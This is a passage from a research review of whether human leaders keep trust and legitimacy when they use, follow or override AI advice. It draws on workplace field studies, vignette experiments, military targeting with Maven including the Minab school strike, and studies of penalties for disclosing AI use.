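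This reverses the prediction that a leader gains authority by agreeing with a good machine. It also puts the leader's standing at risk, because workers who later found that the company had tracked them individually would blame the shift leader who had vouched for it. However, most of the evidence comes from 16 formal interviews with managers, engineers and data scientists. The researchers talked to workers only informally, during a two-day visit to one site.

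The best candidate for an example of leaders gaining authority from software is an investment firm that Korogodsky (2025), in *Recursive Impacts of Algorithmic Management on Trust and Employee Productivity*, calls FinPro. Each employee had to submit 18 ratings of colleagues a week, six of them negative. Software combined the ratings into a profile of each person and sent managers signals about whom to promote, fire or talk to. One of the 35 former employees interviewed said that people who lost their jobs were never combative, because the firm could go through the ratings with them.

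If so, the data made a manager's hardest decision easier to accept. But the interviewee had taken part in dismissals, and the people dismissed may have remembered it differently. The interviewee also worried that colleagues gave ratings that matched what the profile already showed. In that case, a hundred consistent ratings cited by a manager would partly reflect the software's influence on the raters. Korogodsky found that the algorithms both supported and damaged trust.

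### Two leaders at once

*The Bermuda Triangle of Leadership in the AI Era* (2021) uses the term "two-leader situation" for the position of staff in all these workplaces, where software takes over some of a leader's functions and both a human and an algorithm direct employees. The paper identifies three sources of friction: it can become unclear who is responsible, the human and the algorithm can make conflicting decisions, and employees' voice can go unheard. It argues that these frictions may lead employees to question a leader's ability, benevolence and integrity, which are usually considered the basis of trust. The argument is theoretical, but the field studies offer examples of each friction.

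Conflict between a supervisor's instructions and the tracking system is the easiest problem to see. One Amazon worker who trains colleagues scans very little and is recorded as idle unless the worker enters a code by hand. If a supervisor pulls a packer off the line to help a newcomer and forgets the code, the packer is penalised for following the instruction. Staff who have been caught this way may reasonably ask for the code before they move, however much they like the supervisor.

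Whether responsibility blurs depends on whether a manager can correct the record. Ride-hailing drivers can blame the app for a bad result. Amazon workers can also blame the manager, who could have cleared the mark against them and chose not to. Clear responsibility exposes managers to more resentment, but it also gives staff a reason to treat managers' decisions as real. Bankers who have to explain the software's refusals are in the worst position, because they face customers' anger but cannot help.

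Employees lose their voice partly because they lose the conversations in which they used to raise concerns. A crew member at the large chain suspected that the system always put the same colleague at the bar because of speed, but had no way of checking. The same person missed the contact they had with managers before the system came in. At LogisticsCorp, engineers surveyed workers about awkward or badly designed tasks before the measurement but then left them out of the discussion of improvements. Managers can lose their voice too, and staff have little reason to take a complaint to a supervisor who is afraid to pass it on. A Polish manager who asked a few questions at the end of a regional meeting was reprimanded the next day for making the site look bad.

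These frictions concern trust, which can fall even if legitimacy does not. The paper also limits the damage to cases where leaders fail to understand the new situation, so supervisors who learn to manage it could avoid the damage.

### Whether workers accept the system or the supervisor

*A Multi-Layered Perspective on Algorithmic Control Systems* (short title, November 2025) reports a vignette study in which 329 workers judged systems that direct, evaluate and discipline employees. It sorts the choices a company makes into three layers: the control mechanisms, the data behind them, and the way the organisation embeds the system. The researchers varied choices in each layer and measured how far workers felt they would keep their autonomy, how exploited they would feel, and how legitimate they thought the system was.

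Choices in all three layers affected the workers' judgements, and those about data and organisational embedding mattered at least as much as those about control mechanisms. An employer that wants staff to accept a productivity score should therefore consider what it records and who oversees the system, as well as how harshly it uses the score. The LogisticsCorp agreement fits this finding, since it kept the sensors and the analysis but made the data anonymous, participation voluntary and the works council a party to the rules.

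The 329 workers judged the legitimacy of the control system, not of a supervisor, and one could change without the other. Warehouse staff might consider the tracking illegitimate but respect a manager more for shielding them from it, or they might accept the tracking as fair and wonder why they need a manager.

No study seems to have measured the same workers' views of both their supervisor's legitimacy and the software. The field studies describe relationships with supervisors in detail but do not measure whether staff think the supervisor is entitled to decide. Experiments with hypothetical leaders measure views of the leader, but usually not of the system that a company has built around that leader. A study could cover both by varying whether the supervisor can correct the software's record, then measuring views of the supervisor and the software separately.

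The answers would help settle a disagreement about the effect of considerate supervisors. Miszczyński and colleagues suspect that managers who soften the rules make the whole system seem more acceptable. If so, approval of the supervisor and approval of the system should rise together. If workers instead value the supervisor as protection against the software, supervisors should have the highest standing where the system has the lowest.

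## 2020 to 2026: experiments comparing human, machine and machine-advised leaders

Most of the studies below are vignette experiments, which can separate what staff think of their supervisor from what they think of the software around her. That is hard to do with interviews in warehouses and shops. Many of the experiments compare human leaders with machines that have replaced them entirely. The supermarket supervisor has not been replaced, but these comparisons show what people think a human leader has that a machine lacks, and so what she might keep when the machine forecasts better than she does.

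### Machines in the leader's place

Höddinghaus, Sondern and Hertel (2020), in *The automation of leadership functions*, gave 333 workers descriptions of a decision at work. The descriptions varied in whether a person or a computer made the decision, and whether it concerned discipline or mentoring. The workers rated the computer higher on integrity and transparency, and the person higher on adaptability and benevolence (caring about the employee's interests).

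The workers saw no difference between human and computer leaders in the ability to process data, which is supposed to be the computer's main strength. Whether the decision was about discipline or mentoring also made no difference, though one might expect people to want a computer for discipline, where favouritism is the danger, and a person for mentoring. The computer's higher rating for integrity could still hurt some human leaders, because staff who suspect a supervisor of giving easy shifts to her friends have a reason to prefer the software, however warm she is.

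Another experiment measured legitimacy directly, with slightly fewer than 176 people joining a simulated company as "Employee 2". Their leader, who was either an algorithm, a human, or a human known to be humble, settled a moral dilemma about choosing a sponsor. Participants thought the algorithm's decision less fair, trustworthy and legitimate than the humans', and were less willing to accept it. They also thought less of the company when the algorithm decided. The humble human did no better than the ordinary one, so people seemed to prefer a human leader simply for being human. But participants judged the legitimacy of the decision, not the leader's right to make it, and someone who dislikes a decision may call it illegitimate for that reason alone.

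Li and Bitterly (2024), in *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Artificial Intelligence Management*, combined a survey of 400 Chinese delivery riders with three experiments, with 2,350 participants in total. Half the riders were managed only by an app, which assigned orders, fined them for delays and could dismiss them. The other half used the same app but also had human managers, who held daily check-ins, corrected unfair assignments and helped riders challenge penalties. Riders who had only the app saw their management as less benevolent and trusted it less. According to HKUST (2025), the researchers' university, they also considered it less capable.

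The survey is weak evidence about attitudes to machines themselves, because the riders with human managers also got practical help. It is more useful evidence about what human managers can add. In an article for managers, Li and Bitterly report that riders were more likely to trust the combined arrangement when they could see the human's part in it, for example when a manager publicly stepped in after the AI had wrongly penalised someone. Overriding a machine in front of subordinates can therefore raise trust, at least when the override favours them.

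Researchers kept a manager's email or policy decision identical and changed only its stated source. Participants still trusted the AI less, even after the researchers controlled for perceived ability and integrity. But people objected to an AI manager more when requesting bereavement leave than when requesting a holiday, and in routine matters they sometimes trusted an AI about as much as a human manager.

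*How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management* (Li and Bitterly, 2022), an early poster on the project, reports an experiment that also varied how the manager treated people. In a supportive workplace, participants' trust averaged 4.50 out of 7 for the human manager and 3.34 for the AI. In an abusive one, the averages were 1.85 and 1.89. A human leader's advantage therefore depends on decent behaviour. The comparison of humble and ordinary leaders could not have shown this, because neither of those leaders behaved badly.

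### Human leaders with a machine adviser

Few experiments include the arrangement most workplaces have, in which a human leader decides with a machine's help. In *Second-order trust in algorithms*, Taguchi, Tanaka and colleagues (2022) call trust in an AI "first-order trust" and trust in a person who uses one "second-order trust". They preregistered an experiment on second-order trust, publishing their plan before collecting the data.

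In February 2022, researchers recruited 1,400 full-time workers in the United States and kept the 1,011 who passed their checks. Each participant played an employee in the production department of an electronics company whose costs were too high, and the employee's pay depended partly on meeting targets. At a meeting, a financial controller proposed changing the product strategy. The supervisor, Alex, thought about it overnight and told the employee to revise the plan as the controller had suggested. The controller was a man called Bob for half the participants and a machine-learning system called B.O.B. for the other half. The researchers also varied whether business was stable or disrupted by the pandemic.

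Participants then rated two kinds of trust in Alex, each from 1 to 7. Cognition-based trust concerns reliability and competence, with items such as "I see no reason to doubt his competence". Affect-based trust concerns the personal relationship, including whether Alex would listen to an employee's problems.

The researchers conclude that distrust of algorithms spills over to leaders who use them, mainly in affect-based trust and more strongly during a pandemic. Their tables give this little support. Before any adjustment, Alex scored 0.06 points lower on cognition-based trust and 0.01 points lower on affect-based trust when advised by the machine. Neither difference was statistically significant. The sample was large enough that a real drop of more than about a sixth of a point is unlikely on either scale.

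The reported spillover appears only after the researchers adjust for how far participants agreed with the plan. With that adjustment, the machine-advised Alex got 0.17 points more affect-based trust than the human-advised one when business was stable, and 0.05 points less in the pandemic. The difference between the stable and pandemic conditions narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.072). The paper's text presents the 0.17 as trust that the human-advised Alex gained from the pandemic, but in the regression table it is the effect of having a machine adviser. The adjustment could also distort the result if the adviser's identity affected participants' opinion of the plan, which they gave after learning who had proposed it.

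The plain comparison is therefore more convincing. It suggests that a leader who follows a machine is trusted almost as much as one who follows a competent colleague. In Shaffer's medical experiment, by contrast, readers rated the doctor lower for asking a computer but not for asking a colleague. Patients may expect a diagnosis to come from the doctor's own skill, whereas production managers routinely rely on other people's figures. In the experiment by Taguchi and colleagues, Alex never rejected the advice. There was also no version in which Alex decided alone, so the experiment can't show whether taking advice of any kind reduces respect for a leader.

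In *Less human, less positive?*, Lochner, Schmoll and Kaiser compared a human leader, an AI leader and a hybrid of the two. They asked 153 German workers to imagine that, after a year of intensive work on a project, the leader announced whether it would continue. Participants rated their feelings from 1 to 5. After good news, positive feelings averaged 3.93 with the human leader, 3.64 with the hybrid and 3.00 with the AI. After bad news, positive feelings were low with all three leaders, but slightly higher with the AI (2.37) than with the human (2.15) or the hybrid (2.02). Negative feelings did not differ significantly between the leaders.

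People apparently enjoy praise less when a machine is involved. The gap between the human and the hybrid was small given that each group had about 25 people, and the margins of error around the two averages overlap. Lochner and colleagues did not ask about trust, competence or the right to decide. A worker who feels flat after an announcement may still think the right person made it.

For a doctoral dissertation at the University of Oklahoma, *Understanding the Nuances of How Followers Perceive AI Leadership*, Gordon (2026) asked participants about trust. In the first of two experiments, 281 students imagined working for a marketing company under a human leader, an AI leader or a human leader supported by AI ("AI-augmented"). They read emails in which the leader either explained decisions or did not. They also judged how effective the leader would be in a conflict between team members and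 in a data breach.

This experiment gave each leader a character. The human leader cared about employees, the AI leader concentrated on tasks and data, and the augmented leader combined the two. Students who then found the AI less trustworthy may simply have been agreeing with the description. For the second experiment, with 420 students, Gordon removed the descriptions and gave only a label, such as "human leader who uses AI". The average ratings from both, on a scale of 1 to 7, were:

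| Rating | Human | Human with AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, with descriptions | 5.00 | 4.66 | 4.33 |
| Effectiveness in a team conflict, with descriptions | 5.02 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Effectiveness in a team conflict, label only | 4.46 | 4.12 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness in a data breach, label only | 4.60 | 4.13 | 4.49 |

When the leaders were described, trust in the human leader was about a third of a point lower if the leader used AI, a statistically significant difference. When they were only labeled, trust did not differ significantly between the three leaders, although the averages followed the same pattern. This may be partly because students overlooked the label. They identified their leader's type more often than chance would predict, but far from perfectly, and such confusion shrinks any real difference.

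Oddly, students who saw only labels thought that a human leader with AI would handle the data breach worse than either a human or an AI alone. Gordon suggests that a shared decision makes it harder to tell whose judgement it reflects. Admitting to AI use may also count against a leader, as it did for people in thirteen other experiments summarised in OBHDP (2025), a journal of organisational behaviour. In the experiment with descriptions, the three leaders did not differ significantly on the data breach, so the labels-only result needs repeating.

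Whether leaders explained their decisions mattered far more than whether they used AI. In the label-only experiment, average trust was 4.92 when the leader gave reasons and 3.32 when they didn't. Explanations raised trust by about 1.9 points for human leaders with or without AI, but by only 1.0 for the AI leader. This fits Tyler's work on fair procedures and is encouraging for a supervisor who has to justify departing from a forecast. The effect is probably inflated, because besides seeing whether the leader gave reasons, the students read a colleague's email saying whether the leader had explained recent decisions. The students were also about 19 on average and mostly in their first year, so few would have had much experience of being managed.

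### When people don't know who decided

Stock-Homburg (2025), in *AI Leadership*, tested preferences with the source of decisions hidden and with it shown, in two online experiments with 304 and 301 participants. Leaders preferred AI-generated decisions when they did not know the source, but favoured the human leaders when they did. This suggests that people do not judge authority only by the quality of decisions.

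This reversal has two possible explanations. The participants may have recognised the AI's decisions as better and still thought that a person should decide. In that case quality and legitimacy are partly separate, and a human leader could make worse decisions than an AI without losing the right to make them. Or the label may have changed how good the decisions seemed, because people who believe that AI misses the human side of a problem will find faults in a decision once they know that AI wrote it. Quality would then still matter to legitimacy, but people would be misjudging it, and a leader's position would weaken as they learned to judge AI more accurately.

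An experiment could separate a preference for human decisions from a mistaken belief that they are better by telling participants in advance which decision had turned out better. If participants still chose the human's decision when it had turned out worse, they would not be doing so because they had misjudged its quality. Participants in Stock-Homburg's research were also judging as leaders, who have an interest in leadership staying human. Subordinates might care less about that.

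The same reversal, or part of it, appears outside leadership. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), people rated answers to popular questions, and half of them learned whether a person or an AI had written each one. Participants preferred the AI's answers overall, but much less so when they knew the source. Disclosure can also raise ratings. When Yang, Allen and colleagues showed managers at a leading consulting firm work produced with GPT's help, the managers couldn't tell that AI had contributed, and they rated the work higher when they were told. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and rejected any simple account in which people either dislike algorithms or favour them. People sometimes ignore good AI because it is opaque or threatens their autonomy, and sometimes rely too much on bad AI.

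All these participants gave opinions, but a label can also affect how people work. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021) examines the use of AI to write performance feedback for employees. The AI made the feedback significantly more accurate, but employees who learned that their feedback came from AI performed 5.4 per cent worse than those who were told that it came from human leaders, according to Lochner and colleagues. A company could therefore lose some of the benefit of better feedback by disclosing that AI wrote it. The result also suggests a practical reason to keep a human manager, since employees may act on good advice more readily when it comes from a person. It is uncomfortable, though, that the manager would get credit for the machine's work, and they would presumably lose that credit if employees found out.

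### Unethical instructions

A human leader's greater authority can have drawbacks. Four experiments with a total of 1,701 participants tested whether people obey an unethical instruction more readily from a human supervisor than from an AI one.

In the first experiment, 491 people played a human resources officer who had to recommend a salary cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a single parent with a two-year-old. After they named a figure, their supervisor told them to cut the salary by $4,151, saying that a single parent would probably be absent more often. They then gave a final figure. The supervisor was either Alex Davie, a senior specialist, or CompNet, an AI program. Both had the same power over the participant's evaluations, promotions and pay.

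The researchers measured obedience as the share of the distance that participants moved from their own first figure towards the supervisor's:

obedience = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (supervisor's figure − first figure)

Someone who began at $1,000 and ended at $1,788 would score 0.25. Average scores were 0.31 for the human supervisor and 0.24 for the AI, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In both versions, most people mostly resisted.

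The difference persisted when participants believed real money was at stake. In the last experiment, 320 participants recommended a bonus of up to a dollar for a partner whom they believed to be a real person and a single parent. A human or AI supervisor told them to give 8 cents. They moved 40 per cent of the way towards that figure when the supervisor was human and 29 per cent when it was an AI. Nobody lost a bonus, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

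Both supervisors had the same formal powers, so positional power alone can't explain why people obeyed the human more. The researchers' best candidate explanation was "perceived mind", the belief that someone can think ahead and feel emotions, which they tested by changing the supervisors. Giving the AI a human-like voice and telling participants that it could experience emotions made it seem to have more of a mind, but obedience stayed at 0.27. Describing the human supervisor as poor at planning and lacking compassion cut obedience from 0.42 to 0.26, about the same as for the AI. The human supervisor's extra influence therefore depended on seeming thoughtful and humane, which fits the pattern Li and Bitterly found in abusive workplaces.

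People who said that they generally obey superiors without objecting showed the largest gap between the two supervisors. They may defer to people in particular rather than to whoever gives the orders. All four experiments used an unethical instruction, however, so they don't show whether people resist an AI supervisor more only on moral questions or on every question. None included a human supervisor who passed on the AI's recommendation, which is the case that matters most for decision support. A manager could give a machine's harmful advice the extra influence of a human order, or staff might find it easier to object because they could criticise the program without accusing the manager of prejudice.

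### One decision or many

Nearly all these participants judged a leader after a single episode. The readers who rated Alex never learned whether the new product strategy worked, and Gordon's students never saw the AI outperform the human. Such experiments can't detect a gradual loss of legitimacy, whatever their size.

One real outcome can considerably change people's opinions of a manager. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2026), 556 Americans played a short game in teams of three. Each team tried to pick out a robber from five cartoon suspects, and a manager, presented as either human or AI, then awarded an extra £0.50 to the "best player". The experimenters' system actually chose the winner at random. Before the game, participants had no strong preference for either kind of manager. Afterwards, winners rated their manager as more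 trustworthy, competent and fair, and losers rated theirs less favourably.

The award was unrelated to the manager's ability, yet it changed ratings of competence. Subordinates also judge leaders partly by what they get from them. Staff who like their shifts might therefore keep supporting a supervisor with a poor forecasting record, while those repeatedly given late finishes might start citing the machine's better record against her.

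*The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people rated companies' credit over three sessions with advice from an AI. With experience, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's, and their accuracy improved. If staff who see a machine's recommendations every day learn in the same way, they will increasingly expect its recommendations, and their leader's overrides will look stranger to them. That could damage the leader's standing even when she is right. This is an extrapolation, because the credit raters had no leader to compare with the AI.

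*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison with an experiment on academic advising. Participants played a student planning next year's courses with an adviser, Sophia Nguyen, while an AI assistant activated automatically to help the adviser choose and order them. They answered separate questions about their trust in the adviser, in the AI and in the two as a team, which can show whether a machine gains trust at the human's expense or both gain together. However, a student is free to ignore an adviser, and the experiment covers only one planning episode.

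None of these experiments has subordinates watch a machine outperform one leader over many decisions, but such a study would not be difficult. Participants could follow a leader through thirty rounds of a paid task, seeing her plan beside the machine's recommendation and the correct answer after each round. A second group would follow the same leader through the same rounds without seeing the machine's record. Researchers could vary how often the leader is wrong when she overrides the machine, and ask separately about her competence and her right to decide. A few rounds on a matter the machine doesn't cover would show whether any loss of deference spreads. Thirty rounds in an afternoon would not reproduce two months on a shop floor, but they would give legitimacy time to erode, which a single vignette does not.

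## 2023 to 2026: commanders who use AI for targeting and planning

Some military commanders now receive AI recommendations about what to attack. Commanders have far more positional power than the managers in those experiments. A soldier can go to prison for disobeying a lawful order, even with good reasons to think it mistaken, whereas a shop worker who loses faith in her supervisor can look for another job. If a machine's better advice weakens leaders, the effect should be hardest to see in an army, because subordinates have to obey either way.

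### What the software does and when the commander decides

Satellites, drones and radars produce more data than a commander's staff officers can sort through. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), military decision support can now help tell friendly forces from enemy ones, route troops, allocate supplies and generate alternative plans for a commander to choose between. The best-known American system, the Maven Smart System, runs on Palantir software and uses computer vision to find and identify targets. With its help, 20 people in one Army corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000.

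Maven saved time and staff, but it was less accurate than human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. It correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, while the analysts identified 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since, but a commander who rejected one of its identifications at that time was not rejecting a source more accurate than human analysts.

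Typically, the software flags a possible target, analysts check it, and staff officers present it to a commander authorized to approve a strike. In the 2026 war on Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

Commanders can also make the most important choice, how much confidence to require, before any target appears. Early reports about Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants, described operators with only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. A junior officer who doubts one target under such a system is also questioning the threshold a superior set for every target.

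### Why rank does not depend on being right

A commander's right to decide comes from law and appointment. American military law punishes wilful disobedience of a superior officer's lawful command, even when the subordinate knows better. One practical reason is coordination, which Raz also thought central to political authority. Units that each followed their own best guess would get in one another's way or fire on one another.

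Soldiers have a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners. Rejecting a machine's advice usually doesn't make an order unlawful. If the software recommends a faster route for a convoy and the commander picks a slower one, the order is still lawful. But the laws of war require anyone who plans or approves an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A warning that a building might be a school therefore bears on whether the attack is lawful, as well as whether it is wise.

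Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be criminally liable for war crimes by their troops if they knew or should have known about them and did not try to prevent or punish them. They can't pass that liability to software. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, expects leaders to face political penalties as well if a war fails after they adopt a machine's recommendations. These could range from censure to removal from command. Unlike the bankers who have to explain a loan refusal they cannot change, commanders can usually reject the recommendation, so they still have authority over the decisions they answer for.

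### Cadets, algorithms and human analysts

Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers use AI advice. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with the 702 respondents to an earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Horowitz and Kahn had conducted that survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

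Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds per round. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

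| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer from the AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched on advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched on advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The figures for right and wrong AI advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer, and are percentages of all such rounds with AI advice. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

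Kahn and colleagues read the similar figures for correct advice as a sign that cadets are as reluctant as anyone to accept good advice from a machine. The similarity may instead come from how they counted rounds. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine randomly assigned conditions gave AI advice, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

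As Kahn and colleagues also say, the experiment can't show that training made cadets more careful, because nobody assigned people at random to West Point. The cadets took the survey three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had appeared. They were all at one American institution, and more of them were men and more had studied science or engineering. They were also much better at the task. The public got 52 per cent right, barely better than chance with two possible answers, which gave them good reason to take advice.

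The cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, so their training may have helped. But participants' knowledge of AI and experience with it did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. If West Point's training did help, it may have been by teaching the cadets to decide under time pressure.

The cadets seemed to care about how well someone had tested the adviser, and hardly about whether it was a machine. They switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with an AI and 6.1 per cent with a human analyst. Officers who think this way might judge a superior's override by the system's test results. That is a guess, because the participants made the decisions themselves and nobody rated a superior.

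### What senior officers trust

Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers a generation older. In October 2023 he recruited students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, mostly aged 36 to 55. The United States will choose future generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the Army uses a new AI technology. He randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how far humans controlled it and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

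Officers' average trust was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. They also trusted a manually operated system less than one under shared control. Trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the highest toll. Officers were most wary of autonomy when the system carried out strikes, and less wary when it collected intelligence or protected troops.

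Their comments suggest that greater accuracy would not persuade every officer to trust AI. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that AI is "a big part of our future". Another said that AI should not have the final say on whether to go ahead. Lushenko cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers weighed much the same considerations.

The survey is small. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko reported nearly 100 good responses and called the survey a convenience sample. The officers answered more than two years before the war on Iran. More importantly, Lushenko defined trust as the expectation that a technology will perform reliably, and explicitly distinguished it from perceptions of legitimacy. The officers rated the AI, so their answers don't show what they would think of a general who followed its advice.

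### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). One strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 people, 120 of them children, and other reports put it as high as about 180. The case has become the main public example of AI-assisted targeting gone wrong, and press reports give some evidence of what happened to doubts inside the military.

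The building had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. According to Just Security, an American law and policy site, it was fenced off from the base and turned into a school between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019 but the note never reached commanders.

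Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings appeared on the Pentagon's own target-development platform. If that is right, the officials who approved the target were also overriding alerts from the software that held the target list, which warned that its information might be out of date.

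In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources say that the people who reviewed the target late in the process were working from old data and had little reason to doubt it. Semafor adds that the military's AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site the military had already identified. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but it turned that intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer chances to check it.

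Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that a Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had contributed to the strike on an Iranian girls' school. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Neither claim is easy to check, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reports that members of Congress have said the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it. In July lawmakers publicly demanded the release of the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*,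 2026).

These accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources, some of whom may be protecting themselves or their agencies. They suggest that at least one analyst raised an objection that got lost, and that officials in a hurry disregarded warnings. None describes staff officers who thought less of a commander for relying on the software or for rejecting it.

### Contradicting the machine or approving whatever it proposes

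Writers on military AI have worried that commanders could lose their subordinates' confidence in two opposite ways. One is by contradicting a system that staff officers know to be better. The officers would see the commander's plan beside the machine's, as cashiers see their supervisor's roster beside the forecast, and if the commander's plan cost lives, they would wonder why they had risked their own for it. This is Raz's argument with higher stakes, and it is untested, since no study has measured soldiers' opinion of a commander who contradicted such a system.

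In the best-known case of people rejecting a correct machine in combat, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. On that account, the subordinates made the same mistake as their captain, so they had no reason at the time to doubt him for ignoring the system. The case therefore does not test whether subordinates lose confidence in a commander who they know has rejected correct advice from a machine.

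Commanders can also lose their subordinates' confidence by approving whatever the machine proposes. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Balis and O'Neill argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer enough to earn trust in military AI. They expect command to depend less on the genius of a single leader, and they want armed forces to rethink how they train commanders and organise headquarters. If they are right, human approval will not reassure anyone unless the person giving it can still test the recommendation. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* makes the related argument that analysts need to know when to question the machine's recommendations.

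There is some indirect evidence from soldiers. The officers Lushenko surveyed trusted AI more when a human shared control than when it ran by itself, and one wrote that AI should not have the final say. An officer who believes that could reasonably lose respect for a superior whose approval is a formality. But the officers rated technologies rather than commanders, and a commander who signs everything still formally counts as human control. The survey also gives the first worry a little support, because the officers did not want AI left out. They trusted it less when people operated it manually than when control was shared.

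A staff officer who thinks the general simply approves whatever the software recommends will still prepare the next list of targets, and one who thinks the general is foolish to ignore the software will still pass on the order, so their obedience would not reveal that they had lost confidence. The loss would show earlier in the process, for instance in whether an analyst who notices a playground on a satellite image bothers to report it a second time.

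## 2025 and 2026: leaders who say they use generative AI

Managers can draft emails or sort job applications with ChatGPT without telling anyone, whereas commanders can hardly hide their use of Maven because their own staff help to run it. Since 2025, researchers have tested how others judge people who disclose that they used AI. They have mostly found a disclosure penalty, in which others trust these people less or think them less competent.

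Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona's business school, ran the largest set of tests, thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Trust fell in every experiment. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. According to OBHDP, which published the experiments, the pair also tested disclosures by supervisors and attributed the fall in trust to reduced legitimacy. Ober gives no percentage for supervisors, but Schilke and Reimann measured the effect for a managing director in their next paper.

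Trust still fell when disclosures said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output. It also made no difference whether people disclosed voluntarily or because they had to, so a company that requires managers to label AI-assisted work would not protect those who comply. The proofreading result is hard to explain as a judgement about ability, since few people think less of a manager for using a spellchecker. It resembles the finding that people gave lower ratings to doctors who used AI only for administration.

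Perhaps people don't believe claims of light AI use. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up money to punish peers who had used large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and punished heavier use more. They punished people who reported low use more than people whose low use they could see. A manager who says she used AI only to tidy the grammar may meet the same suspicion, although the experiment involved only peers and staff can't impose financial penalties on their boss.

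Trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the AI use, for instance with an AI detector. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann therefore suggest that being upfront may be the better policy. In their results, though, a leader who hides AI use and never gets caught keeps the most trust. Whether disclosure is the better choice depends on the risk of discovery, which is presumably higher for a supervisor whose staff read her messages every day than for a job applicant who sends one cover letter.

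### Why disclosure costs trust

Schilke and Reimann's second paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (*Social Psychology Quarterly*, April 2026), tries to trace how admitting to AI use leads to distrust. It uses "legitimacy" to mean the perception that someone's actions are proper or appropriate for the setting, which is broader than the belief that a leader is entitled to decide.

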